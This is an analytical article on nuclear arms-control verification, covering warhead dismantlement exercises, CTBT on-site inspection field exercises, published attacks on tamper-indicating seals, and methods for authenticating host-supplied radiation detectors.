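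To separate confidence from trust, the researchers controlled the technical information that students received, which should affect confidence, and the human factors, which should affect trust. They then observed how each influenced the students' overall assessment. They collected data from questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and students' comments during play. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) describes the results as qualitative, so they are better for explaining how a judgement formed than for measuring the size of an effect.

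*Seminar on disarmament in Oslo* (Sahling, 2014) describes one scenario that resembled a criminal investigation. In it, an emergency had blacked out the cameras in a store of nuclear weapon components, and students had to verify that nothing illegal had happened during the blackout and that every component was in its place. British and Norwegian experts played the operators. The students negotiated with them for access and tried to reconstruct events from what they said. A Scotland Yard detective and a former UN weapons inspector in Iraq had lectured on method. Sahling does not say whether the blackout had concealed a violation.

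Across all of the Initiative's exercises, Norway and the United Kingdom found that inspectors became more confident when they isolated the weapon parts and kept custody of them, understood how the plant operated, and had the host's active help. Ambiguous or inconsistent information made them less confident. The two governments also warn that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in them for confidence in the process. This danger seems serious because relations grew friendlier during the 2009 exercise and, according to the paper on it, also do so in real inspections.

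These findings concern what makes inspectors feel confident, and the governments' paper does not report how often the students reached the right verdict. If friendly hosts raise inspectors' confidence just as much when the hosts are cheating, a confident report is weaker evidence for a treaty body than it appears.

### Multinational exercises since 2017

In October 2017, Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States held an exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. It covered the period between removing warheads from deployment and delivering them for dismantlement, according to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018). The players also monitored simulated warheads that would stay in service and checked whether the base's declaration was complete. According to Plant, the exercise lasted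 two weeks and used the casings and containers of a retired British bomb.

Inspectors checking whether a declaration is complete face a different kind of cheating, since a host might keep an undeclared warhead in another bunker. The partnership's stated objectives were to give players experience, find uses for future technology and develop procedures, and the statement does not mention a hidden warhead. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) refers to a successful monitoring result. But Plant noted in 2019 that the partners had published no detailed report, and without one outsiders cannot judge what the inspectors might have missed. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the four countries have since divided their work into verification strategies and technologies.

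France and Germany organised two exercises called NuDiVe at a research centre in Jülich, Germany. Kegler, Kirchner and colleagues describe the first, in September 2019, which involved participants from 11 countries and tested whether inspectors could be sure that nobody had diverted fissile material. The University of Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022) announced that the second, in April 2022, would involve seven inspectors and a dummy weapon containing barium and californium. The fictional host, Ipindovia, wanted to show the world that it was keeping its promises.

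The University of Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* contains both teams' accounts of how the second exercise went wrong. After the dismantlement, the container of nuclear material needed an electronic seal. The procedures called for sealing it in the dismantlement room, but the inspectors say that the hosts kept them out of that room for security reasons. The inspectors were willing to use the measurement room, which they had already checked for radiation. A host instead proposed taking the container to the equipment room, mistakenly believing that the only laptop available for the seal had to stay there. The inspector on duty agreed without consulting a colleague.

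Nobody had swept the equipment room for radioactive material or sealed its possible exits, and technical errors had left gaps in the camera footage. The next day, the inspection team decided it could not consider the dismantlement verified. The hosts replied that an inspector had kept the container in sight during the move and that no material could have been diverted.

If this was an honest mistake, as the hosts' report presents it, then the inspection failed to clear an honest host. But a plausible story about a laptop was enough to get an unsealed container into an unchecked room, and a dishonest host could have done the same. The inspection team rightly refused to approve the result, but by then it had no way to tell whether anything was missing.

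The inspectors had worried from the start about working alone. They were overheating in protective suits, and they wanted a second person for safety and to back up their account in a dispute. Ipindovia eventually allowed a "floating" inspector, who could observe and give an opinion but not carry out checks. During the sealing, the inspectors counted up to six hosts around one inspector.

An experiment in Menzingen, Switzerland, in March 2023 did give inspectors something to find. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that one of two containers held depleted uranium projectiles and the other was empty. Measurements correctly flagged an anomaly in the first and found neither material nor significant shielding in the second. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so this was more a demonstration than a trial. UNIDIR's partner also obtained four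 satellite images of the site, taken at different times on one day, to see whether they could help monitor a lockdown, but four images leave long gaps in which a vehicle could come and go.

More recent work has also included exercises without an inspection. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from VCDNP, a think tank in Vienna, describes a three-day workshop for 25 people from every UN regional group. In a tabletop exercise, participants simulated negotiations over how to verify warheads and had to weigh the intrusiveness of verification against the confidence it would provide. Because they did not simulate an inspection, nobody could play a host who tried to cheat during one.

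### Why the hosts cooperated

The organisers had good reasons to begin with willing hosts. If inspectors can't seal a vehicle even with their hosts' help, the method is inadequate and there is no need to test it against an adversary. Britain and the United States first had to find out whether foreign inspectors could work in a weapons plant without learning secrets or breaking safety rules. Britain and Norway also wanted to build trust between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state, which had never worked together on this kind of research.

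Cooperation is also realistic up to a point. A host that has invited inspectors will usually want a favourable report, and delegates at the Initiative's 2011 workshop thought both sides had an incentive to make the inspection succeed. In 2009, the British inspectors felt more pressure to deliver what they had agreed as they realised that the wider world would scrutinise their conclusions. In a real inspection, such pressure could make inspectors reluctant to report a problem.

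Diplomacy probably mattered too. Plant argues that Britain's verification research helped the government defend keeping its nuclear weapons, although this was not the only motive. Plant adds that the diplomatic value of the collaboration with Norway in its first years came mainly from the two countries working together at all. A sponsor with these aims has little to gain from an exercise in which the host cheats successfully.

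Problems that arise in an inspection with a cooperative host are likely to persist, or get worse, with a hostile one. The exercises are therefore good evidence about procedure, access and friction between people, especially as similar problems came up in different countries. Disputes over who controls the equipment arose in both 2010 and 2011, and confusion over which room was which disrupted both the 2010 exercise and NuDiVe. Successes are much weaker evidence, because a cooperative host makes an inspection easier. The *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* from IPNDV, a multinational partnership on disarmament verification, records participants' conclusion that existing ideas should make multilateral monitoring of dismantlement possible. They may be right about the practicalities, but these exercises don't measure how often inspectors would detect cheating.

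Organisers could measure that rate while keeping the atmosphere cooperative. Before each exercise, the host's leader could open an envelope containing an order either to comply or to divert a particular item, and stay equally helpful in both cases. If a coin toss decided the order, inspectors who were guessing would have a one-in-64 chance of judging six exercises in a row correctly. The 2014 student exercise already had most of what such a test needs: a gap in the camera record, a set of components to account for, and experts in the host's role whom the students could question.

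## Field exercises for test-ban inspections with a role-played inspected state

Inspectors investigating a suspected nuclear test would meet a host that another state has just accused of breaking the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Exercises for these inspections are therefore more adversarial than the warhead rehearsals. The script includes a suspicious explosion, planted clues, and a host team that denies everything and bargains over access. These exercises are also the closest available evidence of how such an inspection would go, because nobody can request a real one until the treaty enters into force.

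### What the treaty allows

Any member state may ask for an on-site inspection. Under the treaty text (CTBTO, 2023), the request must rest on data from the monitoring network, information that states have lawfully gathered with their own technical means, or both. The treaty's Executive Council then has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its members must vote in favour. Inspectors are meant to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and to gather facts that may help identify who was responsible. They report their findings for the member states to judge.

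The inspection covers one continuous area of at most 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. The width limit could matter for weak events. For example, by the CTBTO's rough coordinates, the two faint events near Lop Nur in 2020 were too far apart for one inspection area to cover both. Except during drilling, the team may have at most 40 people in the country at once, none of them from the accusing state or the inspected state.

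For the first 25 days the team may look around, take photographs (including infrared images), measure gamma radiation, collect samples of soil, water and air, and listen for aftershocks. It then sends the Council a progress report. Unless a majority votes to stop, the team may then search for cavities and buried objects with seismic surveys, magnetic and gravity mapping, ground-penetrating radar and electrical conductivity measurements. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a separate vote.

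Delay helps a guilty host because the best evidence decays. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015), an observer's account of the 2014 exercise, gives half-lives of 5.24 days for xenon-133 and 35 days for argon-37, two radioactive gases that can seep up from an underground explosion. The table below assumes that the accuser files its request on the day of the explosion and that everyone then takes all the time the treaty allows. It counts only radioactive decay.

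| Day | Deadline | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Team arrives in the country | 45% | 89% |
| 9 | Team starts work in the inspection area | 30% | 84% |
| 29 | Progress report | 2% | 56% |
| 64 | End of inspection without an extension | 0.02% | 28% |
| 134 | End of inspection with the full extension | Practically none | 7% |

The treaty also gives the host ways to slow the team down. Under its managed access rules, the host may cover sensitive equipment, limit radiation measurements to checking whether relevant types of radiation are present, and keep inspectors out of most buildings until the Council has let the inspection continue. It may also declare restricted sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, or 5% of the largest possible inspection area. Inspectors may observe a restricted site with instruments placed at its edge, but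 the centre of a square site of the maximum size is a kilometre away. Some inspectors may enter if they show that they need to.

The host has the final say on access. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means, and it may not use its rights to hide a violation. That ban is unlikely to stop a host that has already broken the treaty by testing.

### How the organisers build an exercise

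The CTBTO has run three full-scale simulations, called Integrated Field Exercises, in 2008, 2014 and 2026. A scenario team invents the suspicious event and plants evidence. An inspection team then searches without knowing the answer, while another team plays the host, which the treaty calls the "inspected State Party". A control team keeps play within the scenario, partly by feeding the players information or artificial data, called *injects*. Evaluators follow the teams and record what worked and what didn't.

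Gaya Pique, de Silva and Labak argue in *A realistic Inspected State Party as a required OSI integrated exercise participant* that the host team keeps the exercise realistic because it stands for a state's sovereign rights. It also lets governments see what they would have to provide if inspectors came. They want the host team to know the area better than the inspectors do, and to have its own computers, laboratory space and communications, since a real state would not be short of resources.

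Their poster describes the host's strategy in a smaller exercise in 2024. The host team offered different plausible explanations for the suspicious event and used national rules on private property to control where the inspectors went. Two escorts were to accompany each field team. If inspectors departed from the agreed plan, the escorts were to stop them and ask their own base for instructions.

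Inspectors guard against a convincing cover story with a working method called Inspection Team Functionality, which is meant to delay conclusions until the facts are in. Every day, the team divides the area into search zones, lists open questions about each one, and ranks possible missions by which questions they would answer. Gaya Pique and colleagues illustrate the danger of judging early with the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. An inspector who has already decided that there was a bomb may see every new road as evidence of one. A rival explanation is useful when the team treats it as a source of questions. If the host blames an earthquake, for example, the team can check whether the aftershocks fit. But the poster does not measure how much the rival explanations delayed or misled anyone in 2024.

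The host team also takes direction from the control team, which attends its meetings. Gaya Pique and colleagues call the host team "an arm of the scenario". If planted clues don't fit together, inspectors may become interested in a place the organisers didn't mean them to investigate. The control team can then use the host team's negotiating tactics to steer them away, which disrupts the exercise less than stepping in directly. So when the host team refuses entry to a field, it may be imitating a government or covering for a mistake in the script. This makes it hard to judge how well the inspectors would cope with a real government's obstruction.

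### Kazakhstan, 2008

In the first exercise, a fictional state called Arcania said that an earthquake had caused a tremor on 22 August. Its neighbour and rival, Fiducia, had its own information about suspicious activity in the area and asked for an inspection. According to the Arms Control Association, 40 inspectors flew to Kazakhstan on 1 September. They searched part of Semipalatinsk, the Soviet Union's main nuclear test site from 1949 to 1989. The Vindicator's *Exercise aims for system to detect nuclear blasts* reports that the organisers picked the site for its remoteness and history.

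The team tried 10 of the 17 techniques that Mackby counts in the treaty. Johnson (2008) reports in *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania* that bad weather delayed the helicopter flights and some of the fieldwork. CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 concludes successfully* records that the inspection ended without evidence of a nuclear explosion. That result is right only if the scenario contained no nuclear test, so "successfully" in the title must refer to running the inspection and cannot by itself measure how well the team could detect a test.

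The 2008 exercise exposed gaps in the inspectors' methods, and the CTBTO spent the next six years on field tests and three smaller build-up exercises. Some participants told Mackby that the 2014 scenario was more plausible and technically credible than the 2008 one. Gordon MacLeod of the CTBTO called the first exercise "only a test drive around the block" in Inter Press Service's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014).

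### Jordan, 2014

The second exercise began with a magnitude 4 event in the fictional state of Maridia at 5:54 a.m. on 28 October. By the formula for tectonically active regions, that magnitude corresponds to a tightly packed explosion of about 900 tons, well above the 500 tonnes that the CTBTO says its network can detect. The network also detected xenon-133 coming from Maridia. The inspectors therefore started with much better evidence than anyone has about the magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur. If Maridia had muffled its test in a cavity, the inspectors might have had no clear signal.

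Weapons and monitoring specialists from seven countries, including China, Russia and the United States, wrote the scenario. Their task force, chaired by Ward Hawkins of Los Alamos National Laboratory, studied 150 possible locations to find the best place to test 15 inspection techniques. The task force set off three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals. It also planted borehole casings and pipes for the inspectors to detect, according to *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques* (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, 2016).

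The 40 inspectors searched 1,000 square kilometres beside the Dead Sea, from below sea level to mountains over 1,800 metres high. They first marked 29 areas of interest, mostly based on what they could see, but soon concentrated on two. One had a new stone platform at the end of a short road, next to a locked door in a hillside. The other was an old quarry with cracked buildings, freshly ploughed land, a recently improved road, and a pipe with wires coming out of it.

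Maridia's team made good use of its rights. When the inspectors showed interest in the quarry, the team declared a restricted site there. When a loose cap came off a pipe in an inspector's hand, Maridia's senior representative demanded an explanation and suggested that the inspector might have to leave. The representative also said that permission to bring in two large machines for sampling soil gas would usually take three weeks. In a real case, three weeks of radioactive decay would leave 6% of the xenon-133. The inspectors got the machines in after a few days.

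Some of this obstruction probably helped the inspectors. Their leader noticed that Maridia seemed to want them out of the area quickly, and took this as a reason to move on to stronger techniques. A cleverer host would obstruct inspectors just as much where it had nothing to hide. The 50 square kilometres that the treaty allows for restricted sites are enough for a dozen full-sized ones, so a guilty host could surround the real site with decoys. Mackby reports that only the control team knew the scenario in advance. If the people playing Maridia were also kept uninformed, they could not have planned such a deception.

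The decisive evidence was gas from the soil at the quarry. The inspectors' samples contained xenon-133, xenon-131m and argon-37 at levels that one expert thought could count as strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. Maridia had a separate answer for almost everything:

- it blamed the tremor on an earthquake, and produced a map of nearby faults
- it blamed the xenon in the air on a medical isotope plant to the southwest
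- it blamed iodine-131 at the quarry on a spill from a groundwater study

Limestone could also account for some of the argon. Maridia found the xenon in the soil much harder to explain.

A host's account is harder to believe when it relies on several unrelated coincidences. If an innocent state had a one-in-five chance of each of these three coincidences, and they were independent, all three would occur in only one in 125 cases. But states request inspections where something already looks odd, so coincidences should be more common among accused states than among states in general. Inspectors who ignored this would be too quick to believe the accuser.

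The gas result was also partly artificial. The soil machines arrived 29 days after the supposed explosion, when about 2% of the original xenon-133 would have remained. There had been no nuclear explosion, so the control team added radioactive gas to some of the samples before the laboratory analysed them. The inspectors still had to choose the right place to sample, and the laboratory had to measure the gas correctly, but the result doesn't show whether enough gas from a real test would have reached the surface there. Mackby notes that a fully contained explosion might leak none.

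Experts who watched the exercise liked it overall but listed several failures. Some inspectors missed obvious signs. The team took too few samples, needed longer than expected to find the iodine-131, and underestimated travel times. It also considered sites that it should have ruled out using data it already had. A high-resolution camera failed on the first flight, and so did some radiation detectors, probably because the CTBTO had not run the equipment often enough in storage. Rodents chewed through cables almost every day, and some data was lost as a result.

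### Namibia, 2026

The third exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia's Erongo Region, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The inspectors were based in the coastal town of Swakopmund. They searched about 900 square kilometres for planted sites, according to Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026).

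The organisers planned for fewer real signals than in Jordan. Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) described plans for a fictional scenario with artificially generated data and no explosives or nuclear material. The exercise was therefore a weaker test of whether instruments can detect traces of a real explosion. The site made the inspectors' task harder in one respect, because the area includes the Rössing Mine and soil naturally rich in uranium, so they could expect radiation unrelated to a nuclear test.

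The 2014 team in Jordan did not use drilling or resonance seismometry, a technique for finding underground cavities. According to the CTBTO's annual report for 2025, specialists tried resonance seismometry that year in a cave area in Slovakia. They also used fibre-optic sensing in seismic surveys, a first for this kind of inspection.

As of early December 2026, two weeks after the exercise ended, there appear to be no published results. This does not suggest a problem, since after the earlier exercise in Jordan the CTBTO scheduled its first review workshop for the following April and a full plan of action for the end of that year.

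### Readiness and the chance of detection

Finding planted evidence shows that an inspection team can find what somebody wanted it to find. Labak and colleagues explain that the scenario team in Jordan engineered features that the inspectors could detect with the permitted techniques. The site was also chosen because it suited those techniques, whereas a cheater would look for one that didn't. The inspectors' instruments could therefore detect everything hidden in the exercise, at least in principle.

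de Silva (2025), in *Bridging the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise*, accepts that some artificiality is unavoidable. Organisers choose the location, make arrangements in advance that a real inspection would have to rush, and relax the limits on team size. Injects are necessary too, but they shift the inspectors' attention. De Silva's advice is to map these departures carefully so that the gap between exercise and inspection doesn't grow too wide.

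Some departures from a real inspection make the inspectors' work harder. In Jordan they had 30 days instead of a possible 130, and the organisers compressed the first 25-day phase into ten days. Charles Carrigan, a physicist who played a leading Maridian, complained that there were many technologies to deploy and little time to use them. With more time, inspectors might have taken the extra samples that the experts wanted. But Maridia had only about 25 people, many doing several jobs, so it could not obstruct the inspectors on the scale that a government could.

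The organisers say they are measuring readiness. Xinhua reports that the Namibia exercise aimed to assess readiness to conduct inspections, and Mackby says the Jordan exercise tested whether the CTBTO could run the logistics, procedures and techniques together. John Walker, who led the evaluation in Jordan, was similarly careful, calling the exercise successful "on its own terms" in the CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*. By that standard the exercises are useful, because they show the CTBTO which equipment and plans need work.

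Even for readiness, the exercises are only a partial test. The CTBTO sent its equipment to Jordan within the six days that the treaty allows for the team's arrival. But for Namibia, some of the equipment went by sea, and the CTBTO had more than a year to prepare after Sri Lanka withdrew as the venue in February 2025. A real inspection would not allow time for sea freight or such long preparation.

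Officials have sometimes claimed that the exercises show more than readiness. The Jordan Times reported that Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said the Jordan exercise had proved that the team could detect any kind of nuclear explosion. The exercise cannot support that claim. If it counts as one planted test that the inspectors caught, the formula for blind trials puts the 95% upper limit on their miss rate at 95%. The CTBTO also has an interest in reporting success. The organisers of the Kazakhstan exercise said afterwards that its success might persuade the United States and other reluctant states to join the treaty, according to AFP's *Nuclear test ban commission hopes to persuade waverers* (2008).

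Full exercises are too expensive to repeat often enough to measure a detection rate. The exercise in Jordan cost about $20 million, including contributions in kind. At that price, the 59 faultless trials needed to bring the upper limit on the error rate down to 5% would cost about $1.2 billion. Testing a single technique would be far cheaper. For example, a crew could run a gravity survey over dozens of plots, only some with a tunnel underneath, and the organisers could count the mistakes.

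An exercise would also be more demanding if the team hiding evidence and the team looking for it had different sponsors. American and Russian specialists did this at a tabletop exercise in Snezhinsk, Russia, in October 1998. According to *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise*, each country wrote a scenario and played the inspected state while the other inspected. A tabletop exercise can't test instruments, however.

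## Attacks on seals and on equipment supplied by the host

Attacking equipment in a laboratory costs far less than staging an inspection, so a small team can try hundreds of attacks. The largest published series of such attacks is on seals. From the 1990s, Roger Johnston led a Vulnerability Assessment Team, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne National Laboratory. The team looked for ways to open sealed containers without an inspector noticing.

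### Hundreds of seals, all defeated

In 1995 Johnston and two colleagues reported in *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* that they had defeated all 79 seals they examined. Some of these were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia extended the study to 94 designs, including 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cables and three electronic seals. Their 132 successful attacks each took between three seconds and about two hours. In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002), Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco added 198 seals and again defeated every one.

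By 2006 the team had results for 244 seal designs. The median attack took 43 seconds and needed $5 worth of tools and supplies, and repeating it on another seal of the same kind cost nine cents. The averages were higher, at 1.4 minutes and $78, because a few attacks were slow or expensive. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added only about a quarter of a second to the time an attacker needed, and high-tech seals were barely harder to defeat than simple ones.

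The team counted a seal as defeated if someone could reach the contents without leaving evidence that the seal's usual inspection procedure would detect. The times are for a well-practised person working alone and exclude the hours spent inventing and rehearsing the attack. Some attacks required the manual skill of an average artist or artisan, but many did not.

The tests assumed a very weak adversary. The Vulnerability Assessment Team's *More Information about the VAT* (2013) describes a focus on rapid, low-tech attacks that almost anyone could carry out. This makes the finding unusually robust, because a government could use the same attacks, as well as others that the team never needed to try.

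### What the figures mean for nuclear safeguards

About 19% of the 244 designs played some role in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out most of these inspections, and people disagree about how far the team's results apply to its seals.

Specialists disagree over whether the IAEA uses the same products. Staff at American national laboratories said that they had modified domestic seals before the IAEA adopted them. Johnston and Maerli replied in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (2003) that the changes were very minor, but they relied on examinations by Johnston's own team, so this is one side's judgement. In 2025, Smartt, writing for Sandia, described the IAEA's requirements for loop seals as stricter than those that commercial products meet. Strict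 requirements are some reassurance, but they don't show how long a seal would withstand a determined attack.

The results of an attack also depend on how the seal is inspected. The IAEA's standard metal seal is a coin-sized copper and brass cap that closes over the ends of a wire. IAEA staff examine the seals after inspectors bring them back, and they verified more than 17,000 in 2021, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This check is much tougher than a quick look at a seal on a lorry door, although it still relies partly on subjective judgement. The Los Alamos definition should allow for the difference, since it refers to the procedure used for each seal. But the published totals don't separate the results by procedure, so an outsider can't tell how the team's attack on any particular safeguards seal would fare under the IAEA's examination.

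The short attack times probably matter less for safeguards than for cargo, because a host may have months between inspections, while a thief may have only a minute alone with a container. A host cares more about how reliably an attack works, which the published summaries don't report. If an attack went undetected 90% of the time, a host that opened 50 containers would have about a 0.5% chance of going undetected every time, compared with 90% if it needed to open only one.

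Many of the weaknesses came from how people used the seals. Johnston and colleagues found in 2002 that simple changes to a seal or its procedures could often improve it greatly, but that users almost never made them. This weakens the claim that seals are inherently useless, but a good design is not enough unless the inspecting organisation trains people to attach and check the seal properly.

In arms control, inspectors may not be allowed to touch a warhead container, so the host's own staff may have to attach the seal while the inspectors watch. Better training can't fully solve the problem this creates. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, warned that few if any seals were designed to guard against an installer with a hidden agenda, who might leave the seal partly open or swap it for another.

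They proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a secret when the inspector sets it and destroys the secret as soon as it detects an opening. An ordinary seal instead stores evidence that someone opened it, and an attacker can erase or hide that evidence or replace the seal with a fresh counterfeit. A counterfeit of the anti-evidence seal is useless because the attacker doesn't know what secret to put in it. One prototype, made from less than $8 of parts, displays the time of opening and a code for that minute, which only the inspector can predict.

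The design is promising, but it works only if the sensor detects the attacker before the attacker reads the secret. It also contains a microprocessor that a host would have to certify. Johnston's team had defeated every seal it studied, but the 2005 paper describes no attempt by anyone outside the team to defeat this one.

Other laboratories have tried to build stronger seals. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010) describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory attacked a seal for the IAEA while they were still designing it. This led to an improved adhesive label but added cost and delay. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, reports that Sandia engineers have made a prototype seal from material that visibly "bruises" when someone tampers with it.

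### Equipment that the host has handled

Radiation detectors pose a harder problem than seals because the host has its own reasons to control them. A detector placed next to a warhead could record or transmit details of the design, so the host often insists on supplying the instrument. The inspector then has to worry that it contains a hidden switch.

Inspectors who bring their own instruments still have to worry about tampering. Under New START, an American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors who supplied the equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host stored it between uses and could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with an inspector present. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* that this kind of certification is a prime opportunity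 for tampering. The risk was tolerable under New START because the detectors only counted neutrons, mostly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Instruments that confirm an object is a warhead would be more complicated, and a cheater would gain more by tampering with them.

MacArthur and colleagues propose a sequence of defences. Both sides design the instrument together and share the building and testing as far as they can. The host then certifies several copies, and the inspector picks one at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and examine. Both sides test the inspection copy together before using it. Geelhood (2001) had recommended several of these checks a decade earlier.

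MacArthur and colleagues assume that both sides are committed to the agreement. A red team would start by assuming that one side is not, and each defence looks weaker under that assumption.

#### Joint design

In a joint design, neither side may include a "black box", meaning any part that the other does not fully understand. The UK-Norway information barrier is the best-documented attempt at a joint design. Each country built a prototype to the agreed design, according to Hoibraten (2011). The device is light, modular and battery-powered, and its electronic unit uses standard commercial components.

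The team wrote the software twice to find out which approach was easier to authenticate. One version is in Ada, which people can read fairly easily, but a program called a compiler has to translate it for the processor. A malicious compiler could insert a switch that doesn't appear in the Ada text. The other is in assembly code, which corresponds closely to the processor's own instructions. That leaves less room for hidden changes in translation, but a person needs longer to check the code.

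Because both versions perform the same calculation, an inspector could also run them on the same data and look for disagreements. This comparison would help if someone had altered only one version. It would not reveal tampering with the detector or the processor, since both versions would receive the same false data or run on the same altered chip.

Someone still has to check the finished device against the drawings. British hosts and American inspectors disagreed over this kind of task in 2011. Even people who can read the whole program may miss a hidden switch. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to write warhead-comparison code that looked innocent but would secretly accept a fake.

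#### Random selection

Suppose the host presents N copies of an instrument and has doctored t of them. The inspector uses one and takes k others apart, and always recognises a doctored copy when taking it apart. The host succeeds if the copy in use is doctored and the k copies taken apart are all clean. The chance of this is

P = (t/N) × C(N − t, k) / C(N − 1, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten copies, of which the inspector takes three apart, the results are:

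| Copies doctored | Host cheats successfully | Inspector finds a doctored copy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% | 33% |
| 3 | 13% | 71% | 17% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% | 2% |

The host's best chance of cheating successfully is about 13%, with a 53% risk of exposure. Doctoring only one copy is less risky, but the inspector is still three times as likely to find that copy as to use it. This ratio depends only on how many copies the inspector takes apart. Building 100 copies instead of ten would make both outcomes rarer but leave the ratio the same, so it is better to spend the money on taking more copies apart.

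These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the inspector's laboratory always finds the change. Suppose instead that the laboratory has only a 50% chance of being able to recognise the host's kind of tampering, which looks the same in every copy. The host's best strategy is then to tamper with all ten copies. Random selection doesn't help the inspector, because the laboratory can recognise the change either in every copy or in none, so the host succeeds half the time. A flaw in a component that both sides bought from the same supplier would have a similar effect.

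Random selection also fails if the host can swap instruments afterwards, as it could have done with the seals in the 2010 exercise. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that people often invoke the method without understanding how to carry it out, and that it can become cumbersome and expensive.

#### Simple or old processors

A simpler instrument gives a cheater fewer places to hide a switch. The analogue barrier described earlier, with about 500 large parts, is an extreme example. In *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) used a 6502, a 1970s processor with a few thousand transistors. Its designers are very unlikely to have planned for its use in warhead inspections decades later, and its features are large enough to examine under a microscope.

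An old chip design protects against a switch that the original manufacturer put in, but not against a host that puts a modern chip in an old-looking package. The inspector would still have to open some chips, which ruins them, and rely on random selection for the rest. Old processors also limit what the instrument can calculate, so they suit a simple threshold test better than a detailed comparison of two warheads.

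#### Testing on known sources

An inspector can test an instrument by measuring samples whose contents are known. American scientists did this when they demonstrated an information barrier to a Russian delegation. They measured plutonium samples, then a classified weapon component, and then one of the samples again, chosen by the Russians.

The repeat measurement would detect an instrument that had broken or drifted, but not a switch that the host turned on only for the weapon component. MacArthur and colleagues add that the samples must contain kilograms of weapons material and stay in the host's building, so it is hard to test the instrument without the host knowing which sample is inside. An electronic pulse generator could imitate different samples at will, but it would bypass the detector.

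The UK-Norway team tested its device on plutonium in two rounds. In 2012 the team measured samples weighing hundreds of grams, with a range of isotope ratios, at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, were present. The team then improved the analysis and in 2014 tested it on internationally recognised plutonium standards.

Norway and the United Kingdom used the results to estimate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail samples in a laboratory, but their 2015 paper gives no rates. They call the device a research tool and say that interpreting its result for an unknown object in the field remains a challenge. Syed, Hustveit and colleagues later tried the method on used reactor fuel (*Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, 2021). These trials all tested measurement. In a red-team trial, testers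 would secretly alter some of the devices and ask inspectors to find them.

#### Sealed storage

Once an inspector has authenticated an instrument, it has to stay unaltered until the next visit. The usual solution is to lock it in a sealed cabinet, which has all the problems of other seals. Johnston and Maerli criticised the IAEA in 2003 for leaving equipment and calibration standards unattended in the buildings it inspects, because the seals on them did not generally provide enough security.

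Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007) argue in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* that seals combined with standard encryption are not secure enough against someone who can physically attack the electronics. An attacker who reaches the sensor can falsify a reading before it is encrypted.

#### A sceptical assessment

In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, written at Argonne around 2010, Johnston and Warner list three requirements for an information barrier: it must work reliably, protect secrets, and convince inspectors even when the host builds and operates it. They think the first two can be met but doubt that the third can. They also think researchers focus too much on software and hidden switches, which are not the most likely routes of attack.

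To support this, they drew up 25 warning signs of "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but barely hinder a real adversary. They judged that 17 applied to work on information barriers and 16 to nuclear seals, compared with six for the rule that two people must be present near nuclear material.

This scoring is weak evidence because Johnston and Warner chose the signs and scored them by their own judgement, and some signs, such as pride in a technology, would also fit many good projects. Their completed attacks on seals make the warning worth taking seriously, but for information barriers they offer only a prediction.

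### Testing with random settings

A newer defence tries to trigger a hidden switch by chance. In December 2025, Jayson Vavrek, who earlier led the MIT experiment with lead hoaxes, and colleagues published a version of *fuzz testing* for radiation detectors in *Science & Global Security*. In fuzz testing, programmers feed random inputs to software to see whether it crashes.

Before handing the detector to the host, the inspector measures a known radioactive source many times, changing the settings at random each time and keeping the list of settings secret. Each measurement produces an energy spectrum, which shows how many gamma rays the detector recorded at each energy. After getting the detector back, the inspector repeats the measurements with the same settings in the same order and compares each new spectrum with the original.

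Radioactive decay is random, so even an honest detector never gives exactly the same spectrum twice. The inspector therefore calculates

χ²/ν = (1/J) × Σ (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

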